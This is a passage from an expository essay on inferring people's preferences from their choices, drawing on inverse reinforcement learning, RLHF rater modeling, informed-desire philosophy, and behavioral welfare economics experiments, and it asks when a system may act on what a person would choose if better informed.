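They give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he will. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help show which explanation is right, just as it would help to offer the woman the box once she knows the digit. But this only works if we assume that Alice wants the same thing in both hands.

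Another approach is to assume the values and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work on professional tennis players that assumes a server gains 1 from winning the game and 0 from losing it. With some further restrictions, researchers can then infer from the direction of the serves how likely the player thinks each one is to work. In the woman's case, if she cares only about money and would sell the box for $180, she must think it has a 90% chance of being full. Assuming instead that she knows it is full gives an equally precise but contradictory answer, that she dislikes the box enough to give up $20 to be rid of it.

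Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, restrict the decision rule. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of *c* and missing a heart attack has a loss of 1 − *c*, so the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*. An observer who sees enough uncertain cases can find *c*, the probability at which the doctor starts treating. The observer learns nothing about *c* from clear cases, because every doctor decides them the same way. The method can even work for a doctor who ignores some of the evidence, if the observer knows enough about the kinds of rule the doctor might be using. But Laidlaw and Russell generally assume that the doctor and observer both know how symptoms relate to heart attacks, whereas the woman and the system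 differ on this sort of point.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption isn't enough, because someone who wants the opposite and plans terribly could also plan consistently. The paper therefore adds the assumption that either the person plans close to optimally or the system already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

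### Experiments with biased choosers

Evans and colleagues had earlier built particular biases into the inference. Their model describes a person by her beliefs, her utilities, the noise in her choices, how steeply she discounts the future, and whether she foresees her own temptations. For example, someone who doesn't foresee that a donut shop will tempt her walks past it and gives in, while someone who does takes a detour. The model starts with probability spread evenly over the possible values and updates on the person's actions.

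They compared the model with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate beliefs gave their highest ratings to explanations of his route that involved temptation. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what he believed. In that case, both they and the model favored false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation.

In a final experiment, 50 people saw an imaginary walker choose the donut shop twice and the vegetarian cafe once. A model that ignores temptation infers that the walker prefers donuts. The full model assigned a 59% probability to his preferring the cafe, and 54% of participants agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to an even split to show that people reliably reason this way. The comparison also can't show that the model is right, because an imaginary walker has no real preferences to check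 it against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn choosers' biases from data, using simulated choosers whose rewards they knew. The choosers moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, easily tempted, or wrong about how reliably their moves would work. The system inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. Its score was the share of the best possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by acting on the inferred rewards.

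| What the system assumed or learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choosers | 67% |
| Assumed choosers who were rational apart from noise | 80% |
| Learned the planner, knowing the rewards in 7,000 of the tasks | 90% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86% |
| Learned the planner, with no such starting point | 3% |

In the last row, 8,000 demonstrations were almost useless without some assumption that people choose fairly well, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect. Learning the planner also lowered the score when the chooser was perfect. An exact model of planning scored 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners, which were neural networks that only approximate planning. Shah and colleagues conclude that systems will need some knowledge of human biases as well as data.

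A system with the wrong model of a person's bias can do damage. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works late into the night and misses the deadline. A system that attributes this to a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that he enjoys the late nights, and delete the draft so that he can write it again. In simulations from 2021, treating a systematically irrational person as if she merely made random errors could be worse than ignoring her behavior and keeping the prior. But a system with the correct model could learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. The walker's detour suggests how. He reveals that he is drawn to the donut shop by going out of his way to avoid it, while someone immune to temptation would go straight to the cafe and reveal nothing about donuts.

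No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters how errors in the model affect the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, a model can be as close as you like to the truth in every situation and still lead to a hugely mistaken reward. However, their proof uses a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data.

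The error in the inferred reward is bounded under an extra condition, which is roughly that raising the reward for chocolate must never push a chocolate lover toward vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/*c* times the error in the model, where *c* measures how sharply choices favor one reward over its neighbors. The same pattern appeared in grid mazes and in a video game about landing a spacecraft, including with data from human players.

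This doesn't help much with the box, because the error there is large. With α = 0.2, a learner that assumes she knows the digit and cares only about money predicts a 12% chance that she will refuse the box, when the real chance is 88%. Hong and colleagues also don't try to show that a learner could discover which model is true.

### Modeling what evaluators believe

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to people who rate AI systems. It gives the example of a rater comparing two routes for a self-driving car, one short and along a cliff, the other long and safe. With the same values, she may prefer the cliff road if she expects the trained car to drive well and the safe road if she doesn't.

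To test this, they showed some participants a video of the car driving well, others a video of it crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The analysis used 46 from each group and kept only answers given with extremely high confidence. Participants who had seen the crash favored caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. This is modest evidence that beliefs affect ratings, but a standard reward model would treat the shift as a preference for caution.

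Dandekar and colleagues also simulated labelers who were wrong about how often an agent moved at random. An agent that never moved at random earned an average of 7.92 when the labeler knew this, and at most 3.49 when the labeler thought it sometimes did. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best result, but when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, a labeler who thought it never did so got better results than one who knew the truth.

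Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating a rating as a judgment of what the evaluator *believes* she is looking at. In their model, she attaches a reward to each of several features. An item's true worth is calculated by multiplying each feature's reward by its strength in the item, then adding the results. Her rating is calculated the same way, but with the strengths she believes the features have.

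In one example, a reviewer rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because she never believes she is looking at a flaw, her ratings contain no information about how she values flaws, and a system could even conclude that she likes them. If she also rates a fifth piece with the same features as the one she misread, and this time spots the flaw, the difference between those two ratings is the value she puts on flaws. The two pieces are an unrecognized equivalence, and her inconsistent ratings of them give the system the information it needs. More generally, the system can recover her values if every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations she has believed she was seeing.

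However, the system needs an accurate model of what she believes. Suppose the two features in the example of the woman with the box are dollars and whether the payout depends on an obscure digit. She rates the $200 envelope at 200, so a dollar is worth 1 to her. She rates the box at 180. If the system assumes she expects $180 from the box, it will infer that the digit feature is worth nothing to her. If it assumes she expects $200, it will infer that the feature is worth −20. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might supply a description of people's beliefs broad enough to include the true one, but they have not tested this.

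Raters may also fail to notice a difference that matters to them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to another as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value she would see after full consideration, β is how much attention she gives that difference, and η is any default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. An even split between two answers could mean that the answers are equally good (Δ is near zero) or that raters can't see the difference (β is near zero). Xing proves that for any set of values and attention levels, some set of defaults fits the comparisons perfectly.

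Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and in each comparison most raters pick the better answer. If B's advantage over C is much easier to see than A's advantage over either, B beats C by a wide margin while A beats both only narrowly. The standard method can then rank B above A. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, show some of the inconsistency that uneven attention would produce, though Xing notes that pooling different voters could produce it too.

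Most of this work assumes that a person's way of choosing stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption, which would matter once the woman learned the digit. A system that pooled her choices from before and after would fit a single set of values to two different states of knowledge. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies these methods to AI systems, inferring a model's preferences together with quirks such as repeating its last move or planning only one step ahead.

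### Data that would separate the readings

The three hypotheses about the woman all fit her original choices but make different predictions about others. A system could offer her variations on the box and ask the lowest price at which she would sell each. Suppose the 10,000th digit is neither 1 nor 2, so every box below holds $200.

| Box | Error | Preference | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty if the 10,000th digit is 1 | $180 | $180 | $180 |
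| Empty if the 10,000th digit is 1 or 2 | $180 | $180 | $160 |
| Empty if the first decimal digit is 9 (she knows it is 4) | $180 | $200 | $200 |
| The original box, after she learns the digit | $180 | $180 | $200 |

The box with two losing digits tests for the belief reading, because only someone unsure of the digit would care about the extra way to lose. The easy digit tests for the error reading, because the habit of marking down conditional prizes applies even when the answer is obvious. Explaining the digit to her also tests for the belief reading, provided the explanation doesn't change what she wants as well.

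These tests separate the hypotheses as written, but someone could revise the preference reading to say that her dislike grows by $20 with each losing digit and vanishes once she knows the answer. It would then match the belief reading in every row. To reject it, the system has to assume that people seldom have dislikes that track probabilities so exactly. That is a normative assumption, though an easy one to accept.

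Response times provide another kind of evidence. Xing analyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices showed which bar they thought was closer but almost nothing about how much closer it was. Their response times did carry some information about this. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This was a test of eyesight, and nobody knows how well the result carries over to preferences.

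Even if it does, timing may not help much with the box. Under all three hypotheses, she values the box at $10 less than the cash, so there is no obvious reason to expect her to decide faster under one than another. Timing could at least show whether she read the rule. If she refuses the box before anyone could have finished reading the note, her refusal is poor evidence of what she believes or feels about the digit.

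## The case for correcting: what a better-informed version of the person would choose

Suppose the prices the woman puts on other boxes favor the belief reading. A system that knows the digit then has an argument for taking the box on her behalf:

1. She cares about outcomes, in this case how much money she gets, and not about how anyone describes them.
2. The box and the envelope lead to the same outcome, $200.
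3. She values them differently only because she doesn't see this.
4. If she saw it, she would value them alike.
5. A system that serves her should follow what she would choose if she saw it.

If all five are true, the system should take the box over $190, and it should not record a dislike of boxes.

The argument holds even if she did nothing wrong. Always taking the $190 was her best policy without knowing the digits, and over ten boxes, one of them empty, it earns $1,900. A system that looked up each digit would take the nine full boxes and take the $190 instead of the empty one, for a total of $1,990.

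Only arithmetic can establish premise 2, and the argument fails if the supposed equivalence is false or leaves out something she cares about. Premises 1 and 3 are claims about her psychology, and anyone who accepts the preference reading will reject at least one of them. Premise 4 is a prediction, and it does not follow from the first three. A person can learn that two things are equal and still treat them differently out of habit, or the lesson may change what she wants. Premise 5 is a claim about what a system ought to do, and philosophers and economists have defended versions of it for decades.

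### Informed preferences

Many philosophers hold that what is good for a person depends on what she wants, but they usually admit that she may not actually want what is good for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. The usual remedy is to ask what an idealized agent would want, meaning an imagined version of the person who has fuller information and reasons better.

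The economist John Harsanyi applied this idea to public policy in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, which Sen and Williams edited in 1982. He separated a person's manifest preferences, which her behavior reveals, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a fit state of mind to choose. Manifest preferences can rest on false beliefs or careless logic, so Harsanyi thought society should go by the true ones. His view is premise 5 with society in place of the system.

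Harsanyi also mentions careless logic, which extends the idea from factual equivalences to some logical ones. A careful reader of the lung cancer figures would notice that the two versions match. But the woman wouldn't find her digit just by being careful, so we have to count it among the relevant facts and tell her what it is.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind. The information must be available, by which Brandt meant the science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic. The digits of the square root of 2 qualify because they are in a public file. Brandt also required that the process not rely on someone's prestige, on evaluative language, or on rewards and punishments,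 so a desire that changes because a famous person praised something has not passed his test.

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) gives the best-known version. Railton imagines a traveler, Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton also imagines Lonnie-Plus, who reasons perfectly and knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so Railton concludes that clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

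Railton asks what the informed self would want *the uninformed self* to want, because the two can have different needs. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, but he may well want Lonnie to get some. The informed woman would want her uninformed self to pick the box today, but also to go on pricing such boxes at $180, since that is the right price for someone who can't find the digits. A system can therefore correct this one choice without changing how she generally chooses.

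Railton's account doesn't establish premise 5 by itself. He defines what is good for Lonnie, but it doesn't follow that a waiter should bring water when Lonnie orders milk. Premise 5 also requires the claim that serving someone means pursuing her good in this sense, even where it departs from her instructions. Harsanyi makes a similar claim about policy.

There may be no definite answer to what she would want if fully informed. Railton concedes this, but he points out that we are fairly confident about the effects of small changes in what a person knows. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. The woman needs to learn only one digit, so her case avoids many of the difficulties that critics find in idealized agents, including those Zhuang (2025) raises in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

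### Knowing more and thinking faster

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applied the idea of informed preferences to the design of AI. Its example is similar to the woman's case. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but his friend knows that the diamond is in box B.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing Fred box A wouldn't really help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for box A only because he guessed the diamond was in it (premise 1 applied to Fred). If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B (which corresponds to premise 4). Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his "volition", as opposed to his decision.

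Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to all of humanity. In an essay, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should start by acting on what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, insofar as those wishes agreed. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the essay obsolete almost as soon as it was published, because it confused a starting point for an AI with a description of a nice place to live. That confusion doesn't affect his treatment of a single person like Fred.

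"Knew more" covers Fred's diamond and the student who takes Cicero and Tully for two men. "Thought faster" covers equivalences that follow from what a person already knows. Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate setup of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler way after another week of thought. He explicitly counts extra computing power as thinking faster, so his idealized version of the woman can work out the 10,000th digit herself.

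He also proposes a measure, which he calls distance, of how far a system has gone beyond the person's actual decision. It depends largely on how hard the result would be to explain to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before the result seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. Taking the box is at a short distance, no matter how long the arithmetic is, because she would agree as soon as someone showed her the digit.

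Yudkowsky thinks that people helping their friends should extrapolate only a short distance from what those friends want now. He says we are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of meddling in their lives. If a friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept his decision. Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a very powerful AI. In his view, a genie that warned Fred a wish was dangerous and then granted it because he insisted would not help him. But he also wants the AI to demand much stronger grounds for doing something on a person's behalf than for preventing something she would regret. Where her extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, it should stop or ask its programmers instead of guessing.

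### Which of the two valuations to trust

Even if all five premises hold, they may not determine what a system should do. Suppose a patient chooses surgery when she reads survival rates and radiation when she reads death rates. Once she sees that the two sets of figures are equivalent, she should make the same choice both times, but the premises don't determine which. She might settle on either treatment, and until she does, the system has no better-informed choice to substitute for hers.

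The woman's case is easier because one description is plainly better than the other. She can read what she will get on the envelope's label, but she has to work it out from the box's rule. Her $200 valuation of the envelope is therefore good evidence of what $200 is worth to her, unlike her $180 valuation of the box.

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, turn this difference into a method of measurement. Their terms are standard in behavioral welfare economics, which studies how to judge what is good for people who don't always choose well:

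- An *instrument* is something a person chooses for what it leads to, such as a medicine or an investment.
- Its *consequences* are what she actually cares about, such as her health or the money she ends up with.
- A *characterization failure* is a misunderstanding of which consequences an instrument leads to.
- A choice is *welfare-relevant* if it is free of such failures. Economists who take this approach judge what is better or worse for a person only from choices of this kind.

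Ambuehl and colleagues ask a person to value the same instrument under two descriptions. The complex description names the instrument and leaves her to work out the consequences, while the simple one states them. If she understands the instrument, the two valuations should match, so the researchers attribute any gap to misunderstanding. The distinction between instruments and consequences supplies premise 1 of the argument for correcting, and attributing the gap to misunderstanding supplies premise 3. Both are assumptions of the method, and they are easy to accept for investments because few people value investments for their own sake.

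Ambuehl and colleagues prove that the gap between a person's two valuations is approximately the most that such a misunderstanding can cost them in one purchase. Suppose someone offers to sell the woman the box. She rightly buys it below $180 and rightly refuses it above $200, but between those prices she turns down a box that is worth more than it costs. This loses her $10 at a price of $190, and almost $20, the full gap, at just over $180. The typical loss is smaller. If every price from $0 to $200 is equally likely, one offer in ten falls between $180 and $200, at an average loss of $10, so she loses an average of $1 per offer.

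Other biases could distort both valuations. Suppose the woman doubts that anyone will really pay her, and halves her price for both the box and the envelope, to $90 and $100. The gap shrinks to $10, but she still values the envelope more, and every other gap of hers shrinks in the same proportion. The researchers show that, under fairly broad conditions, the method can therefore rank two ways of teaching her without anyone knowing how strong her other biases are. It would go wrong if her doubts applied only to the box, for example because she distrusts people who hide prizes behind digits. The gap would then reflect her distrust as well as her ignorance of the digit.

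Other biases create a deeper problem for premise 5, because correcting one mistake can make another more harmful. Ambuehl and colleagues cite the case of people who eat too much but also overestimate the calories in their food. Telling them the true figures may lead them to eat even more. Ambuehl and colleagues answer that researchers should work like engineers redesigning a rocket, each team fixing its own part on the assumption that the others will fix theirs. That seems a sensible way to divide research, but a system acting for a particular person today can't assume that somebody else is about to cure her overeating. It needs some reason to think the better-informed choice will also be the better one.

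### An experiment with compound interest

Ambuehl and colleagues tested the method on investments that pay compound interest, whose growth many people underestimate. The introduction to the 2021 working paper mistakenly equates $5 invested for 36 days at 2% a day with "roughly $20" received in 36 days. At that rate, money grows by a factor of 1.02³⁶, or about 2.04, so $5 becomes about $10.20. The researchers' list of the tasks that subjects faced gives the amount as $10, which would grow to about $20.40. A system that relied on the introduction would conclude that people who correctly valued the $5 investment at about $10.20 had undervalued it by half.

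The subjects were American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. The first experiment, in 2014, had 504 subjects, and the second, in 2018, had 401. The analysis covers the 803 subjects whose answers were orderly enough to yield a clear valuation.

In 2014, one group watched a video on compound interest taken from a popular investment guide, while a control group watched one about index funds. Two more groups saw parts of the compound-interest video. The substance-only version explained how interest compounds and taught the rule of 72, which says that money growing at 2% a day doubles in about 72/2 = 36 days. The rhetoric-only version kept a short explanation of compounding but dropped the rule. The rest was mostly encouragement to be frugal, stories of small sums that became fortunes, and the claim that Einstein called compound interest the most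 powerful force in the universe. In 2018, the full video came with six practice questions and automatic feedback on each subject's mistakes, and the control group had similar exercises on diversification.

Everyone then valued ten future payments under both descriptions by choosing between each payment and various immediate sums. The simple description might be $20 in 36 days, and the complex one the proceeds of $10 invested at 2% a day for 36 days. The researchers didn't tell the subjects that the two matched, and the matching tasks usually weren't consecutive. At the end, the subjects took a five-question test on compound interest. The researchers paid each subject according to either one randomly chosen decision or the test, so careless answers could cost them money.

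The table gives the average test score and the average valuations in cents per dollar of future payment. The last column is the average gap between each subject's two valuations, ignoring which was higher.

| Group | Test score (of 5) | Complex description | Simple description | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, control | 1.96 | 59¢ | 72¢ | 24¢ |
| 2014, full video | 3.41 | 73¢ | 73¢ | 23¢ |
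| 2014, substance only | 3.23 | 63¢ | 72¢ | 22¢ |
| 2014, rhetoric only | 2.46 | 78¢ | 78¢ | 20¢ |
| 2018, control | 1.85 | 60¢ | 73¢ | 26¢ |
| 2018, full video with practice | 3.45 | 75¢ | 80¢ | 19¢ |

By the usual measures, the full video worked equally well with and without practice. Test scores rose by about a question and a half, and people valued the investments more highly, as they should if they had been underestimating them. But the average gap fell by more than a quarter with practice, while the small change without it was well within chance. These figures are from the working paper. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi 2022) also reports that only one of the two interventions reduced the average severity of people's errors.

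The group averages for the 2014 video are misleading. Valuations averaged 73 cents under both descriptions, which suggests that the video fully corrected the mistake, but the typical subject's two valuations were still 23 cents apart. Only about 60% of the control group undervalued the investments, while the rest priced them about right or too high. The video generally raised valuations, so it helped people who would otherwise have undervalued the investments and made other people's valuations less accurate. A preference learner that pooled these people would conclude that they now recognized the equivalence, even though their valuations were, on average, about as inaccurate as before.

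### Moving a valuation without improving understanding

The partial videos show that the change in valuations had little to do with understanding. People who saw the rhetoric-only version scored only half a question better than the control group, but their valuations of the investments rose by 19 cents, more than with the full video. People who saw the substance-only version scored over a question better, but their valuations rose by only 4 cents, which could easily be chance.

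The rhetoric also reduced the average gap slightly, from 24 to 20 cents (p = 0.031). Ambuehl and colleagues attribute this to luck. Most subjects undervalued the investments, so enthusiasm for compound interest moved more people toward the correct value than away from it. It would have widened the gap in a group that initially overvalued them.

This complicates premise 4, that she would value the two things alike if she saw that they were the same. If we test the premise by teaching her, matching valuations afterward would be poor evidence that she had recognized the equivalence, because the rhetoric-only video brought the group's averages together, at 78 cents each, with barely any improvement in understanding. Brandt's rule against prestige and evaluative language would exclude the remark about Einstein, and a system meant to find out what a better-informed person would choose needs a similar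 rule for its own explanations.

The substance-only group shows that someone can also know the principle and fail to use it. In an earlier write-up, *A Method for Evaluating the Quality of Financial Decision Making* (2014), Ambuehl and colleagues report that after these lessons people were less likely to calculate simple interest by mistake, but made other mistakes instead. So "seeing it" in premise 4 has to mean knowing that *this* investment pays about $20, not just understanding compound interest in general. Similarly, the woman with the box understands her rule and lacks only the digit.

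The experiment doesn't test premise 4 in the form the argument needs, because nobody in it learned directly that two particular descriptions matched. The method assumes that someone who knew what the investment paid would value it as much as the plain payment. This is very plausible for sums of money on a known date, but would be less plausible for a medical treatment, where explaining the risks can frighten a patient as well as inform her.

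Teaching can also change what people want, as Railton warned in a footnote about measuring informed preferences. In 2018, the lesson with practice raised people's valuations of the plain payments by about 8 cents, even though these involve no compound interest. Perhaps it made them more patient, or more attentive to the future. After Ambuehl and colleagues adjust for this by dividing each gap by the valuation of the plain payment, the lesson still reduces the average gap from 38% to 25%. But a system that taught someone and then recorded her new choices would record partly what she had wanted all along and partly how the lesson had changed her wants.

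Even the successful lesson left a gap of 19 cents on the dollar. Some of this may be noise, since people asked twice about the same payment might answer differently, and a difference in either direction adds to the gap. Still, it would be rash to assume that a short explanation removes a misunderstanding.

### How much proof a correction needs

In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) examine how well economists can identify improvable choices. They call a choice *improvable* if a planner with the same information as the person, full knowledge of the person's goals and a perfect ability to work out the best option would have chosen differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be the best use of a person's limited time and still lead to an improvable choice.

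This describes the woman well. She made no mistake in taking the cash, but a planner who knew only the rule could have computed the digit and taken the box. The history student's preference for Cicero over Tully isn't improvable in this sense. The argument for correcting applies to him too, but it rests on the system's better information rather than on better computation, as it does for the woman.

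The researchers ran several experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. When their tests found that people had misunderstood the options, this reliably indicated that their choices could be improved, but the tests missed a substantial share of improvable choices. People can understand every option and still fail to pick the one that best serves their goals, as happens on the error reading. Asking people how confident they felt did not solve this problem. Some reported low confidence because the outcome was uncertain or because they liked both options about equally, not because they thought they had chosen badly.

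Bernheim and colleagues think it is worse to label a good choice improvable than to miss a bad one, at least when the label will be used to justify overruling someone. They favor a high standard of proof for applying that label. They also doubt that any evidence could show that a person who understood her options and chose well among them should have had different goals. If the woman knows the digit and still prefers the cash, this approach gives a system no grounds to take the box for her.

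### What it costs to leave her valuations alone

Suppose the woman owns the box, and a trader who has computed the digit offers her $185 for it. She thinks it is worth $180, so she sells. He then offers her the $200 envelope for $195, and she buys it. She thinks she has gained $5 on each trade. But she began with a claim to $200 and still has one, and she received $185 and paid $195, so she has lost $10 to the trader. If he had offered just over $180 for the box and charged just under $200 for the envelope, he could have taken almost $20, which is the gap between her valuations.

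Because the trader knows the digit and she doesn't, this sequence of trades doesn't show that her preferences are irrational, which is what decision theorists often use such sequences to argue. If the digit had been 1, he would have paid $185 for an empty box. A trader who bought such boxes at $185 without knowing their digits would lose an average of $5 on each, and she would gain that amount. Her position is like that of anyone who deals with an insider, except that an insider normally needs access to a secret, while anyone with a computer can find this digit.

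The example also assumes that she cares only about the money. On the preference reading, she sold something worth $180 to her for $185 and bought something worth $200 to her for $195. She has $10 less in cash but is rid of a box that bothered her as much as losing $20, so the trades left her better off. The trader's profit therefore can't prove that she wants the system to correct her, though it does show what her ignorance costs her if the belief reading is right.

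She could, of course, decline to sell. A stranger eager to buy a box like hers probably knows something about it, and a sensible person might refuse for that reason alone. Refusing every buyer would protect her from the trader, but she would also lose sales to honest buyers who don't know the digit. They may also offer $185, which is a good offer given what she knows.

Refusing to trade also doesn't fix her original choice between the box and $190, which costs her $10 even if nobody is trying to exploit her. Being suspicious of the cash doesn't help, because declining it means choosing the box.

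She would have to know which boxes were full to avoid only the bad trades. A preference learner that copies her prices has the same problem, and it may handle far more offers than she would, from traders who are free to test what it will accept. If it has computed the digit, it can refuse the $185 on her behalf and still sell a box it knows is empty. But then it is already correcting her valuations, because it is pricing each box by its actual contents.

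## The case for staying with the person's own point of view

A system that prices each box by its contents uses a valuation that the woman did not make and could not have made. Someone might object that it should respect her point of view instead. That could mean any of these rules:

- The system should do what she chose.
- The system should serve her goal as she understands it.
- The system should not act on reasons she cannot assess.

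The rules give different answers about the box. In each situation below, the box holds $200 and the alternative is $190 in cash.

| Situation | Do what she chose | Serve her goal | Use only reasons she can assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| She took the cash over the original box | Cash | Box | Cash |
| She took the cash over a box that is empty only if the first decimal digit of the square root of 2 is 9 | Cash | Box | Box |
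| She told the system to take whichever is worth more and spare her the arithmetic (original box) | Box | Box | Cash |

She can assess the easy digit herself, because 1.9 × 1.9 is far more than 2. For the original box, she can assess only the nine in ten chance that it is full without help, and that chance favors the cash.

Whether the person can assess a reason depends on what counts as assessing it. She can't follow 100 million steps of arithmetic, but she could look up the digit in a published file or run somebody else's program. If that is enough, the system only has to tell her where to look. A stricter standard that required her to follow the reasoning herself would also stop her from acting on a blood test.

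She wouldn't need to trust the system very much, either. She starts out 90% sure that the box is full, and it is worth more than $190 to her once she is over 95% sure. Suppose the system reports whether each box is full or empty, and is wrong equally often about both kinds. By Bayes' rule, a report of "full" makes her more than 95% sure as long as the system is wrong less than about 32% of the time. She has more reason to worry about a system biased toward reporting "full" than about one that makes careless mistakes, because she would learn nothing from a system that called every box full.

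Overriding a person's choice to serve her own goal is a form of what Thoma (2026) calls "means paternalism" in *The precision fallacy*. Means paternalism helps people reach goals they already have, while ends paternalism replaces their goals with others. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate is an ends paternalist. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out that the child isn't making a mistake, because chocolate is pleasant and the child can't yet understand the reasons against it.

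Correcting the woman is defended as means paternalism, so the defense holds only if she has a definite goal and the system can tell what that goal is.

### Can a better-informed self speak for her?

Informed-preference theories define what is good for a person as what an idealized version of her would want. The philosopher David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that there may be no single answer to what that idealized person would want. A person can take in the same fact through words, figures or pictures, and each may move her differently. This is a problem for using idealization to settle framing effects, because the lung cancer patient has to read the statistics in some form. The natural reply is to show her every form. Her choice would then not depend on which one she happened to see first, but this doesn't guarantee that she will settle on one treatment.

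David Sobel raised a different problem in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). To compare two lives properly, the idealized agent would have to know what each is like from the inside. But the experience of an Amish person who knows of no other way to live depends partly on that ignorance, and nobody can have it while remembering the alternatives. The agent might live each life in turn, forget it, and recall them all at the end, but Sobel doubted that this would produce a single authoritative ranking. Connie Rosati added in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that so much information would change a person's character and concerns, which makes it unclear why the original person should defer to the new one.

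These objections are serious for choices between ways of life, but as Railton's reply suggests, they have little force against a change as small as learning one digit. It still matters how we idealize the woman. Imagining that somebody tells her the digit adds one fact to what she knows and leaves her otherwise the same, while imagining that she works it out in her head gives her a very different mind, which might never have had any use for guesses about arithmetic.

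In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch raised the more basic question of why we should consult the wants a person would have if she were better informed, rather than the wants she has. We read a thermometer in good light because there is a temperature to get right. Someone who thinks that things are good for a person *because* she wants them can't give the same reason for consulting her better-informed wants, since on that view there is no independent fact for them to get right.

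Sobel wrote his 2009 essay on idealization partly to answer this. He argued, roughly, that a want is for something, and a person who misunderstands an option is not really responding to it. Better information lets her respond to the option as it really is.

The woman's case needs even less than that, because she already wants the money. The system only has to add where the money is, without consulting an idealized version of her. Enoch's question matters more when information would change the person's goal, as when a patient would care less about a few extra months after living with a treatment's side effects.

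### Is there a rational chooser inside her?

Economists often treat inconsistency in a person's choices as a mistake and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without it. Critics call this preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that it assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology, and that nobody has given a psychological account of how this agent reasons.

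One of their examples is a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who received the mug first and could then sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Either way, each student would leave with the mug or the money. The difference is hard to defend, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

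Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who made the cafeteria example famous, would go by what Joe would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this version of Joe "SuperReasoner". He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how it would affect his health. But suppose his values don't determine how to weigh the two. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. Better reasoning would then not remove Joe's inconsistency. SuperReasoner could adopt a fixed preference for the sake of consistency, but he would be inventing it rather than uncovering one Joe already had.

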